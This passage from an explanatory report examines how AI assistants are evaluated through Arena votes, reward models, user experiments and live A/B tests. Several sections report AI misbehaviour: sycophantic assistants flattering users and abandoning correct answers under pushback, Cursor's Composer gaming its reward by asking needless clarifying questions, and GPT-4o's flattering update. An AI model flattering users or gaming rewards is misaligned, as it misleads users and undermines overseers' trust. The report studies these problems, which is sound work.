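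It also means annotators rarely see how one version handles a whole conversation. By the fifth turn, the chance that a particular version wrote all four earlier replies is one in 16. If one version's reply includes a good question early on, the other version may write the replies that follow the user's answer. Static rating has a similar limitation, because an older model usually wrote the earlier replies.

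Reward models predicted live choices less accurately than static ones. Meta's latest reward model, trained on preferences collected up to late December 2024, matched 74.6% of static preferences but only 65.0% of live ones. An earlier model, trained on data up to September, matched 57.5% of static preferences and 51.3% of live ones in the December batch, so its live predictions were barely better than chance. Meta attributes the difference to the changing nature of live conversations, but live ratings may also be noisier or depend more on the individual annotator. In either case, a reward model's scores for responses to stored prompts are weak evidence of what people will prefer in the middle of a conversation.

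Arena also collects votes during ordinary one-model chats. Since March 2026 it has turned 10% of these chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models, and it began counting those votes in May, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. The prompts tend to be longer and harder than in its usual comparisons. Voters also showed two new biases, favouring the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena now corrects for both with extra terms in the Bradley–Terry model, much as it does for style.

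### Who the raters are

Paid annotators can follow written guidelines and judge the same pair several times. Meta relied mainly on trained annotators because signals from users, such as whether they replied within ten minutes or gave a thumbs-up, stayed noisy even after heavy filtering. But the choice of conversations can change the result. For one release, a reward model trained on users' conversations predicted a win rate of 70.7%, while one trained on internal conversations predicted 43.7%.

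Volunteers on public arenas know what they wanted from their prompts but often don't know the right answer, which may partly explain why raising accuracy from 7 to 10 adds so few votes. Fradkin and colleagues also estimate that 16% of Arena's voters give no weight to judged accuracy, though the judge's errors may account for some of that.

Experts should be better at spotting mistakes, and so less swayed by polish. Neither Fradkin and colleagues nor Zilinskas and colleagues had experts and volunteers judge the same answers, so their data can't show how large this advantage is.

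Different groups of volunteers also disagree. Compar:IA's ranking correlates at 0.78 with Arena's ranking for French prompts, no higher than with Arena's overall ranking, so language alone does not explain the difference between the two sites. People who use a model for their own work, like the programmers who voted in their code editors, may have different preferences again. In any group, the answer people prefer may not be the one that helps them most.

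In July 2026, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*, the site introduced AutoEval, which replaces some human voters with a reward model. A new model answers a real prompt that already has a stored answer, and the reward model chooses between the two answers. Arena then combines these votes with human votes on other models to calculate a rating. This is much faster than waiting for visitors to vote, but the reward model learns the preferences of past voters, including any bias towards length. Meta's results suggest that it will also need regular retraining.

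### Private testing on Arena

A high rank on Arena brings publicity, which gives developers a reason to build models that appeal to its voters. Singh and colleagues studied about two million Arena votes from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the site. They found that developers could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions leading up to the Llama 4 release, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025.

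In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Arena's leaderboard. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that users were puzzled because the model seemed worse than others ranked below it. Meta had apparently entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed slightly from the one it released. Arena responded that it had helped Meta with testing before release, as it had many other developers.

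Singh and colleagues disagree with Arena about how much private testing inflates a score. They simulated the effect, but one part of their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, and another part gives about 50 points from 20 versions. Arena objected that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions' scores vary. Arena's own estimate was a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive.

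If luck were the only factor, Arena's figure would be about right. After 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest-rated of 50 identical versions would look about 14 points better than it is. After 1,000 votes, the minimum that Arena now requires, it would look about 25 points better.

Even small errors can change a model's rank. Singh and colleagues submitted the same checkpoint twice under different names, and it received ratings of 1,069 and 1,052. Arena correctly pointed out that the confidence intervals overlap, but four other models ranked between the two entries. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

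Real differences between versions have a more lasting effect. If 27 versions vary in length, tone and formatting, picking the one with the most votes selects the version that best suits Arena's voters. Collecting new votes removes the effect of luck but not this advantage, because voters really do prefer that version. Arena argues that helping developers find their best model is good. But that version will also be best for a company's own users only if they want much the same things as Arena's voters.

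Developers can also train on Arena data. Singh and colleagues tested the effect on ArenaHard, a benchmark built from Arena-style prompts. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little. Arena replied that ArenaHard uses an LLM judge instead of human votes, so the experiment doesn't show that a model's Arena rating would rise as much.

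Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allow developers to test several versions of a model anonymously and receive the results privately. If a developer later releases one of these versions, Arena marks its score as preliminary until it has enough new votes, but the rules don't specify how many. In its 2025 reply, Arena planned to require 2,000 new votes if a developer tested more than ten versions at once. A developer that offers a model on Arena before its public release must now confirm in writing that the released model is identical to the one on Arena, and Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if they differ. Arena also publishes a list of retired models. The rules do not include Singh and colleagues' proposals to publish every tested version's score and to limit how many versions a developer can test at once.

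Arena also has a financial interest in good relations with developers, because it sells evaluations to the companies whose models it ranks. Its annualised revenue reached $100 million in June 2026, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

In the same month, Arena launched a leaderboard for agents that relies on users' behaviour rather than votes alone. Its measures include whether people download the files an agent makes and whether they ask it to try again. This should reduce the reward for answers that merely look good, although people may still download a polished spreadsheet without noticing that a figure in it is wrong.

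## Whether people prefer the assistant that helps them more

Raters in a side-by-side comparison don't have to use the answer they choose. To find out whether people favour the assistant that helps them more, researchers have to record both what people say about each assistant and what they achieve with it. Only a few experiments have done this, and in several of them the two measures disagree.

### A planning step that improved the work

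Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, had 297 US office workers write two short briefs, one about a four-day week for city employees and one about hybrid work at a client company. All of them could chat with GPT-5.3 and edit its drafts. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, randomly assigned 153 people to an extra planning step for the first brief. After the writer's first request, the program asked who would read the brief, what it should convey and what the reader should do next. It then suggested kinds of analysis, a structure and points to cover, and the model produced a draft only after the writer had chosen. The other 144 people used ordinary chat for the first brief, and everyone did for the second.

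An LLM judge scored the briefs from 1 to 4 on seven criteria, such as the quality of the argument. On the first brief, people with the planning step scored 0.09 points higher (95% interval 0.02 to 0.16), or about 0.3 standard deviations. Yet they rated the AI 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale, felt less in control and reported more mental strain. A team that used user ratings to choose between the two interfaces would have released the one that led to lower-scoring briefs.

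The evidence that quality improved is fairly strong, but the size of the gain is uncertain. People who rated 107 of the briefs found a much larger gain than the judge did, 0.44 points on the first brief. However, the judge saw plain text, while the people saw the original formatting and may have been swayed by the greater number of headings in the planning group's briefs.

The low ratings are also defensible. The planning step raised the average time for the first brief from 16 minutes to 28, and a busy worker could reasonably decide that such a small improvement wasn't worth 12 more minutes. But some of the benefit came on the second brief, when both groups took about 11 minutes and people who had used the planning step still scored 0.07 points higher. They had already rated the AI's helpfulness by then, so their ratings couldn't reflect that benefit.

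### Developers who misjudged their own speed

In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested whether programmers judge an assistant better when they have worked both with and without it. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each task. When the tools were allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

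Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% interval 2 to 39%). The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. On a task that takes an hour without AI, they would have needed about 71 minutes with it but thought they had needed 48. The 19% comes from times the developers themselves reported for each task, so it was their overall impression that was wrong. They did each task only once, so they couldn't see how long it would have taken under the other condition.

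The slowdown in the first trial is no longer a good guide to how AI tools affect developers' speed. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 4% less for the 47 new developers (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because some developers refused to join a study that would make them work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The first trial may have had a milder form of this problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

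More recent evidence also points to a speedup. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration (reported in Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The estimated rate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Developers who say that AI makes them faster are therefore probably right today, even if those in the first trial were wrong.

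They may still misjudge how much faster they work with AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question. Speed can increase more than value because people use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with, such as building a dashboard their project hardly needs. METR suspects that even the value estimates are too high. Its own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest value estimates of any group it looked at.

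### Strong models that did not help patients

The writing and programming experiments compared ratings or beliefs with results. A large medical study compared participants' results with a model's performance on its own, which is closer to what a benchmark measures. A revised version of *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) summarises this study, by Bean and colleagues (2026). It asked 1,298 members of the public to identify the relevant conditions and decide what to do in ten medical scenarios. Some of them could use one of three LLMs.

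The models did well when they handled the scenarios alone, but people using them were no better than a control group at deciding what to do, and worse at identifying the relevant conditions. Bean and colleagues traced this to conversations that failed to convey important information, and to users who had trouble acting on the models' suggestions. Medical training may not solve the problem. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, access to an LLM didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, although the model did well alone. With only 50 physicians, the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

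Suppose a hypothetical model identifies the right condition 95% of the time when it has all the facts. If users supply those facts in 60% of conversations and accept a correct suggestion 70% of the time, they end up with the right answer in 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 40%, of conversations, counting every other case as a failure. A second model is right only 90% of the time but asks better questions, so users supply the facts in 80% of conversations. They then end up with the right answer in 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%, of conversations. A benchmark that states all the facts in the prompt would still rank the first model higher.

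### Assistants that agree with their users

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when doing so makes its answers less accurate or harms the users' interests. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) created four versions of an assistant by varying GPT-5.4-mini's standing instructions. They told an "objective" version to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, and two sycophantic versions to validate the user, one mildly and one strongly. The fourth had no special instructions. They randomly assigned each participant to one version. In one study, 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, and rated the assistant on five-point scales. In the other, 198 people wrote two emails and revised them after getting feedback from the assistant. An LLM scored the emails from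 0 to 5.

The table combines these results with those from a benchmark in which a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer. The satisfaction and respect figures are differences from the objective version, adjusted for participants' characteristics.

| Version | Accuracy after pushback | Satisfaction | Respect | Improvement in emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – | +0.34 |
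| No special instructions | 59.6% | +0.64 | +0.78 | +0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.47 | +0.71 | +0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.52 | +0.81 | +0.24 |

People liked the objective version least, although it was by far the most reliable under pressure. This difference in reliability did not show up on MMLU-Pro, a standard benchmark where nobody argues with the model. All four versions scored between 53% and 54%.

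These results don't show that people prefer wrong answers, because the ratings come from discussions of opinion, where no answer was correct, and the accuracy scores come from different questions. The instructions also changed the assistant's tone, so people may have disliked how it disagreed more than the disagreement itself. The objective version did not clearly help people write better emails. Its effect on the final score, compared with the version without special instructions, was somewhere between −0.13 and +0.18 points. Feedback from all versions raised scores by 0.30 points on average, so the study could have missed a difference about half that size.

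The strongly sycophantic version was no more popular than the ordinary version, which had no special instructions, so a team might be able to remove the worst sycophancy without lowering the assistant's ratings. But the ordinary version already sided with the user 72% to 80% of the time on three sets of questions where a neutral assistant would do so half the time.

Sycophancy can also affect people outside the conversation. In two of the studies in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people consulted an AI about personal conflicts. Those who used a sycophantic model rated its answers higher in quality, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again. They were also less willing to repair the conflict, perhaps because the model was less likely to mention the other person's point of view. This result measures only what people intended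 to do, and some may have had good reason not to apologise. The evidence of harm is clearer when a task has a right answer. Naveed and Fain cite a 2026 study by Bo and colleagues in which sycophantic help could keep users from correcting misconceptions in a technical task.

### Why ratings miss benefits

Ratings and results sometimes agree. In *Echoes of AI* (2025), habitual AI users finished a programming task about 60% faster than the control group, and developers with AI help also felt more productive. People probably notice a difference that large, but they can easily overlook a 19% slowdown spread over many different tasks. The difference between two versions of an assistant is usually much smaller than the difference between working with and without AI, so users may be bad at the comparisons needed to decide which version to release.

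People also usually rate an assistant before they know the consequences of using it. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 52 developers in which AI help lowered scores on a comprehension test, except when developers used it for explanations instead of handing over the work. A developer may be pleased with the help right after a task and discover what they didn't understand only when the code breaks. But ratings can change with experience. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) compared two assistants that gave alerts during a time-critical task. Users found one helpful in 93% of scenes and the other in 84%, and the gap grew over 20 scenes as ratings of the weaker assistant fell. Ratings from only the first few scenes would have understated the difference.

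Having to make an effort can feel like poor service even when it improves the result. Kewenig and colleagues compare their finding with a 2019 classroom experiment by Deslauriers and colleagues, in which students learned more from active lessons but felt they had learned less. Participants in the writing experiment also had a strong tendency to avoid effort. Although the best briefs earned a bonus, 40% of people pasted much of the task's wording as a prompt for the second brief.

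But making people think doesn't have to feel unpleasant. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested ways to stop about 700 learners from leaving too much of their thinking to an AI. Learners found it less effortful to work with feedback on how they were thinking than with a reward for effort, by 0.6 points on a nine-point scale, and not significantly more effortful than using AI without such feedback. People can also misjudge their effort. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), programmers who read code with AI help reacted 11% more slowly in a side task, a sign of greater mental load, but they reported no more effort than those without AI and understood the code no better.

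Finally, many users can't check whether an answer is right, which is often why they asked. They have to judge by what they can see, including how much the assistant seems to approve of their work. Naveed and Fain asked for feedback on arguments, poems and mathematical work, with and without a remark that the user really liked the piece. The version without special instructions gave more positive feedback after the remark in 95% of the cases where an LLM judge saw a difference. A writer who receives this praise can't tell that the remark produced it.

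A team can avoid these problems by giving people a task and scoring what they produce. The writing experiment found an effect of 0.29 standard deviations. By the rule of thumb for live tests, detecting an effect that large takes 16/0.29², or about 190 people per group. If each person worked for 45 minutes at the £20 an hour that Kewenig and colleagues paid, wages for both groups would come to about £5,700, which is affordable for a major change to a product. The difference between two checkpoints of the same model could plausibly be a quarter as large, and detecting it would take 16 times as many people and cost about £91,000.

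### When preference is a legitimate goal

A company might reply that users, not the company, should decide what is good for them. This argument is strong when the experience itself is the product. If someone wants a bedtime story, a game character or a pleasant chat, no later exam or medical outcome can show that they chose wrongly. The same applies to the tone and format of answers that are equally correct. But what people enjoy for one evening may differ from what they would choose for a year, so a single rating is weaker evidence about a companion they talk to every day than about a story.

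The argument is weaker when people use an assistant to get a result that they can't judge at the time, such as a medical decision or a tax return. They may well prefer the friendlier assistant, but they would presumably stop preferring it if they learned that it gave worse advice. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey by Coelho and Hale in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than anything else they wanted from AI. Respecting users' preferences could therefore mean following the preference they state in general or the one they show after a five-minute chat. A user's approval is also not enough when someone else bears the consequences, such as the other party to a quarrel or a colleague who has to maintain the code.

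Writing tools fall in between. Workers can decide for themselves whether a slightly better brief is worth another 12 minutes, but they can decide well only if they know about the improvement. Offering the planning step as an option may not be enough because, as Kewenig and colleagues point out, people are likely to decline a tool that feels less helpful. For such products, a team could first require that a candidate's users do at least as well on a scored task, then use ratings to choose among the candidates that pass. If the task were to submit a form, the wordier assistant for government forms would fail the first test, however much raters liked its answers.

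## How live A/B tests are run and what they miss

A paid experiment with a scored task measures what people achieve in one sitting on work someone else chose. In an A/B test, the team observes people doing their own work for days or weeks, but usually without a score, so it has to infer from what users click, type and return for whether the new version served them better.

### Assigning people to versions

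A team can randomly assign users, conversations or single messages to a version. Most tests assign users, so that each person keeps the same version and the team can measure whether they come back. Assigning conversations would give more units to compare. But a bad answer on Monday may discourage someone from returning on Tuesday, when they might have had the other version, so the harm from one version would lower the measured results of both. A workplace tool may need a larger unit, such as a whole company, because colleagues edit the same files.

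Software usually assigns users to versions with a hash function, which turns a user's ID into a number that looks random but is the same every time. Zhang, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents*, describe a 54-day test at Google Labs of a tool that designs app screens from written requests. The new version drafted several design options before coding and picked one at random, so that repeated requests would produce less similar designs. The team hashed users into 1,000 buckets and gave each version 100 buckets, or 10% of users. For the first four days it gave each version only 1%, which limits how many users are affected if a new version is broken. The social media app RedNote also gave each version of its AI search 10% of traffic, according to *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026). GitHub tests Copilot on a small share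 of users and draws a new sample each time.

Before reading the results, a team should check that the groups have the intended sizes. Suppose it planned an even split of 200,000 users but finds 100,800 with the old version and 99,200 with the new one. Chance would produce a gap that large about once in 3,000 tests. Perhaps the new version crashes on slow phones before the software records the visit. The users with the worst experience are then missing from the data, and the new version looks better than it is. In the Google test, the daily count of active users, summed over the test, was 1.3% lower with the new version. Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether users had left or the groups had differed from the start.

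Most of GitHub's tests run for at least seven days, though the shortest ran for five and some for 14. Longer tests can correct early impressions. Nine days into the Google test, users of the new version seemed to be asking for more corrections. Over the full 54 days, 37.9% of conversations with the old version included corrections, compared with 38.1% with the new.

Teams that check results every day and stop at the first significant difference will see many false alarms. With seven daily checks, each at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 17%. A sequential test brings this back to 5% by setting a stricter limit at each check, in this case about 2.5 standard errors instead of 1.96. Rydberg (2026), in *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*, recommends sequential tests for stopping early when a change is clearly doing harm. Stopping early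 because a change looks beneficial is riskier, since the first days may not be typical.

Precision also depends on how much users differ. People who use an assistant heavily one month mostly did so the month before, so a team can predict each person's result from earlier behaviour and analyse only the difference between the actual and predicted results. If the correlation between the two periods is 0.7, this removes 0.7², or about half, of the variance, and the test needs about half as many users. The effects being measured may still be tiny. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a five-week test on tens of millions of members of a streaming service. Adding explanations to recommendations led to 0.3% more sessions in which members found something to watch, an increase the company considered meaningful.

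### What the signals mean

Teams should choose the primary metric, the one a change is meant to improve, before the test. Each common signal can rise for a good or a bad reason.

| Signal | Good reason for a rise | Bad reason for a rise |
|---|---|---|
| Retention (users return on a later day) | the assistant was useful | it flatters them, or their problem is still unsolved |
| Conversation length | users bring harder work | the assistant keeps misunderstanding |
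| Regeneration (users ask for another answer) | they want to compare ideas | the first answer was poor |
| Thumbs-up | the answer was right and clear | the answer agreed with them |
| Accepted edits | the code is better | more suggestions appear, or users stop checking |
| Resolved tickets | the problem is gone | the customer gave up |

Companies handle this ambiguity differently. RedNote's team treats time spent reading an answer as a sign that it helped, although a badly organised answer also takes longer to read. Zhang and colleagues record how many projects end after a single visit but don't treat either a rise or a fall as an improvement, since the user may have finished or given up. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are less ambiguous but scarce. The Google test collected 6,112 from 3.39 million tasks. Thumbs-down ratings per screen were 14.6% lower with the new version, but the 95%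 interval was from 32.8% lower to 3.5% higher.

Tracking the result for longer gives a better signal. GitHub counts the characters that a programmer accepts and still keeps after 30 seconds or five minutes, which excludes suggestions that people accept and immediately delete. It caps each person's total at 35,000 characters so that a few heavy users can't dominate the average. But the count can still include faulty code, which can easily stay in place for five minutes.

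Guardrail metrics limit the damage from optimizing a single metric. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* notes that showing more suggestions can raise both acceptances and interruptions. GitHub requires the intended improvement and no statistically significant loss on any guardrail. That rule alone would be weak, because a small test rarely finds a significant loss. For example, if completion falls by 0.1 points with a standard error of 0.3, the fall is not significant, but the 95% interval extends to a loss of 0.7 points. GitHub therefore also delays a release when the results are too uncertain to rule out harm. A non-inferiority test makes this requirement precise. The team sets the largest loss it would tolerate, such as 0.5 points, and the candidate passes only if the data exclude a larger one.

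When a test tracks many metrics, some will move by chance. The Google results list 17 metrics for the full period, with no correction for their number, and three have intervals that exclude zero. If nothing had changed and the metrics were independent, about one would be expected to. GitHub doesn't correct for the number of metrics or candidates either, and acknowledges that its significance levels don't control false alarms across the whole search. A simple correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With four candidates and five success metrics, each comparison would have to be significant at 0.25%.

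Spotify's *Risk-Aware Product Decisions in A/B Tests with Multiple Metrics* explains that adding guardrails doesn't require a stricter false-positive limit, because a candidate must pass all of them and each one makes it harder for a bad change to get through. However, each one also makes it harder for a good change to get through. If a good candidate has an 80% chance of passing each of five guardrails and one success test, and the results are independent, it passes all six only 26% of the time. To restore an overall chance of 80%, each test needs enough users to give the candidate about a 96% chance of passing it.

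### How often live tests succeed

Spotify publishes unusually detailed figures on A/B tests across its products, not only those with language models. About 12% of the tests end with a shipped change that improved at least one success metric and made no metric worse. About 64% give a valid result that can guide a decision, including a detected loss or a clear finding of no effect. According to Spotify's *Beyond Winning*, these rates come from the two parts of the company that run about 80% of its experiments. Restarted tests count separately, which lowers both rates. Many tests cover technical changes that nobody expects to please users.

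Spotify also reports that teams roll back about 42% of launched experiments, but it is less clear what this figure covers. Rydberg, writing for the business that sells Spotify's testing platform, first says that all these rollbacks protect guardrails, which are secondary metrics such as session length, crash rates and retention. He then includes changes that failed to improve their target or helped too little to justify the added complexity. Even so, after testing on users, teams rolled back many changes that they had believed in and that had passed internal review.

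When few ideas work, a larger share of the apparent successes are luck. Suppose a useful change has an 80% chance of showing a significant gain and a useless one has a 2.5% chance. A 12% success rate would then mean that about 12% of changes really help and that 18% of the apparent successes are false. The share of false successes is probably lower at Spotify, because many unsuccessful changes do harm and so are less likely to look good by chance.

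### What randomisation leaves out

Random assignment protects a comparison from outside events because they affect both groups. Partway through the Google test, the company replaced the models behind the tool, and the server error rate in the old-version group fell from 1.30% to 0.33%. Comparing the new version after the upgrade with the old version before it would have made the design step look like a large improvement. Within each period, the version with the design step had slightly more errors than the old version.

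The comparison is fair only for the outcomes, people and period the test covers. Users may try a feature more because it is new, and Rydberg describes gains that disappear within weeks. A team can look for this novelty effect by plotting the difference between versions against days since each person first saw the change. Benefits can also appear late, as some benefits of the planning step did in Kewenig and colleagues' writing experiment.

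Some harms take longer to appear than any ordinary test lasts. A programmer who hands too much work to a model may lose skills over a year, and a person may gradually come to depend on a chatbot. MIT Media Lab, reporting joint research with OpenAI, found that extended daily use was correlated with worse outcomes, but people who were already unhappy may have used the chatbot more. A one-week test could not settle whether the use caused the outcomes, because someone's wellbeing may hardly change in a week.

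Other effects fall on people other than the user, such as the colleague who has to repair the code or the recipient of a misleading email. If the colleague is in the other test group, this biases the comparison. Suppose the new version writes code quickly but carelessly, and a teammate with the old version spends the afternoon fixing it. The new version would look better than it is, because its user finishes quickly and the repair time counts against the old version. Assigning whole teams to one version would prevent this but leave far fewer units to compare.

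The same problem can arise between the models. A fair comparison assumes that one person's result doesn't depend on which version other people have. Jeunen (2023), in *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models*, points out that this assumption fails when both versions learn from the pooled data of all users. In a simulation, five methods repeatedly chose which of 11 items to recommend. Each item had a fixed chance of being clicked, between 5% and 15%. "Greedy" methods always picked the item that looked best so far, while others sometimes tried less promising items to learn about them.

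With pooled data, the greedy methods were among the best, because they could learn from data that the exploring methods had sacrificed some performance to collect. When each method learned only from its own results, an exploring method called Thompson sampling came first, and another exploring method rose from last place to second. A company that chose a greedy method based on the pooled results would therefore remove the exploring methods whose data had helped it perform well.

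Jeunen's example is deliberately simple and gives no estimate of the error in real products. Language models that learn nothing during a test don't have this problem, but it could affect assistants that retrain on live feedback or use records of past conversations from both groups. Keeping each group's data separate fixes it, but leaves each version with less data to learn from.

### A rare harm in a one-week test

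OpenAI acknowledged in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It called such cases rare but gave no rate, so the rates in this example are invented.

Suppose that each week, an assistant's old version worsens a delusion badly enough to cause a crisis in 1 user in 100,000, and a new version does so in 3 in 100,000. The company tests both for one week, with 100,000 users in each group, and identifies every case. It should expect one case with the old version and three with the new, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance. For a significant result at the 5% level, the new group would need six cases if the old group had none, or eight if it had one. The test would therefore detect the harm only about 3.5% of the time. If the new version were released to 100 million users, it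 would cause about 2,000 more crises a week than the old one.

An 80% chance of detection would require roughly 800,000 users in each group. Running the test for eight weeks with the original groups would give the same chance if the risk stayed constant. If the harm took a month of conversations to develop, the one-week test would record no cases.

The usual metrics would not help. Three people in 100,000 can change a retention rate by at most 0.003 percentage points, and they might raise it, since a person absorbed in a delusion may talk to the assistant every day.

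A company doesn't need a statistically significant difference to act on something this serious, because one transcript can be enough. But a team that looks only at averages would never find that transcript. If an automatic screen caught all three cases and wrongly flagged one harmless user in a thousand, reviewers would have about 103 people's conversations to read, which is manageable.

### Whether live tests select for retention

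Many companies keep an update if it brings users back. Updates change a model's behaviour in many small ways, and the changes that raise retention survive, as in natural selection. Over many updates, this could produce a model that is good at retaining people, even if nobody trained it for that purpose.

Suppose each candidate affects retention in two independent ways. It adds h by being more useful and k by holding attention, for instance with flattery or an unnecessary follow-up question. The live test measures only h + k. If both follow bell curves centred on zero, the expected share of any measured gain that comes from holding attention is

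Var k / (Var h + Var k)

When real improvements are hard to find, k may vary more than h. If k's standard deviation is twice h's, k's share is 4/(1 + 4), or 80%. More precise tests wouldn't change this, because the team would still be measuring the sum of h and k.

Launch decisions alone, however, shape a model only weakly. Each one accepts or rejects a whole update, and a company may make a few dozen a year, whereas ordinary training adjusts a model using millions of examples. The concern is much stronger when user behaviour also guides training or the choice of checkpoints, as it now does at several companies.

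Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Composer model on users' responses and can release a new version every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that A/B tests showed 2.28% more edits that stayed in the code and 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. But the model also learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. The share of responses with edits fell until the team noticed and changed the reward. This is good evidence that a model will exploit a flaw in a reward based on live user responses when it is trained on that reward. It doesn't show that A/B tests would have the same effect without such training.

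Meta selects for engagement more openly. *CharacterFlywheel* names engagement as the main measure of success in live tests of Meta's AI characters. For another Meta assistant, Li and colleagues built an offline tool that predicts engagement before any user sees a candidate. Meta uses it to choose among training checkpoints and adjust the standing instructions. Part of the tool predicts whether a user will start a new session within six hours. A developer with such a tool can select for engagement among all its checkpoints, not only the few that reach a live test.

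OpenAI said in an August 2025 statement that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. But it also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as evidence of usefulness. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reported that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and that the company aimed to raise daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. A company can honestly try both to help users and to bring them back more often, but these aims conflict when an update makes people return without helping them.

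The GPT-4o update of April 2025 seems to be such a case. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, also summarising the New York Times, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, but others overruled the team when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. The live results therefore helped get a flattering model released, though they may not be the reason it was flattering. The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* reports that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o heavily on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. Early versions trained this way barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning.

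The mechanism is real, but in the clearest examples companies trained models on user signals as well as using those signals to choose launches. To isolate the effect of launch decisions, a company could compare the updates it shipped with those it rejected to see whether the shipped ones produce more flattery or more needless questions. Outsiders rarely see the rejected versions, so they can't make this comparison.

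One remedy is to choose metrics closer to what users want. Cursor's count of edits that stay in the code is harder to raise by flattery than a count of daily visits. Cursor's experience with clarifying questions shows that such metrics still need monitoring. They are also hard to find for open conversation, where there is no equivalent of a code file to show whether the advice worked.

Another approach is to keep some users on the old version for months. Spotify's search team withholds all product changes from a group of users for a quarter, then runs one experiment on that group to measure the combined effect. This shows whether many small reported gains add up to a real one. But the group first sees the changes at the end of the quarter, so a short final experiment would still miss harms that develop slowly. To find those, the team would have to compare the group with users who had the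 changes all along. Keeping an old language model running is also expensive, and *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026) reports that business platforms often can't do it. If the long comparison still measures only retention, a model that encourages users to depend on it will look better the longer the comparison runs.

Guardrails can block an update that raises retention but harms something else. Spotify requires some guardrails in every experiment, so a team eager to launch can't leave them out. But its required guardrails include core engagement, and GitHub's guardrails include the share of users who accept suggestions on at least two days. Guardrails like these protect against updates that make people abandon the product, but they could also block an assistant that solves problems in fewer visits.

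A guardrail can also come from a test without live users. A company could run Naveed and Fain's test, in which a simulated user keeps arguing for a wrong answer, and reject any candidate model whose accuracy falls, no matter how many more users return.

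## Two recorded pipelines, from GitHub Copilot and Meta's AI characters

Companies rarely publish how the same candidates did both offline and with users. Two papers from 2026 come closest to doing so. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, which Microsoft released in November, covers 24 candidates that reached live tests. *CharacterFlywheel*, which Meta released in March, covers 15 versions of the model behind its AI characters. In both papers, some candidates that looked better offline did no better with users, or did worse. At Copilot, staff also found faults that neither the benchmarks nor the live metrics had revealed.

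### Copilot's funnel

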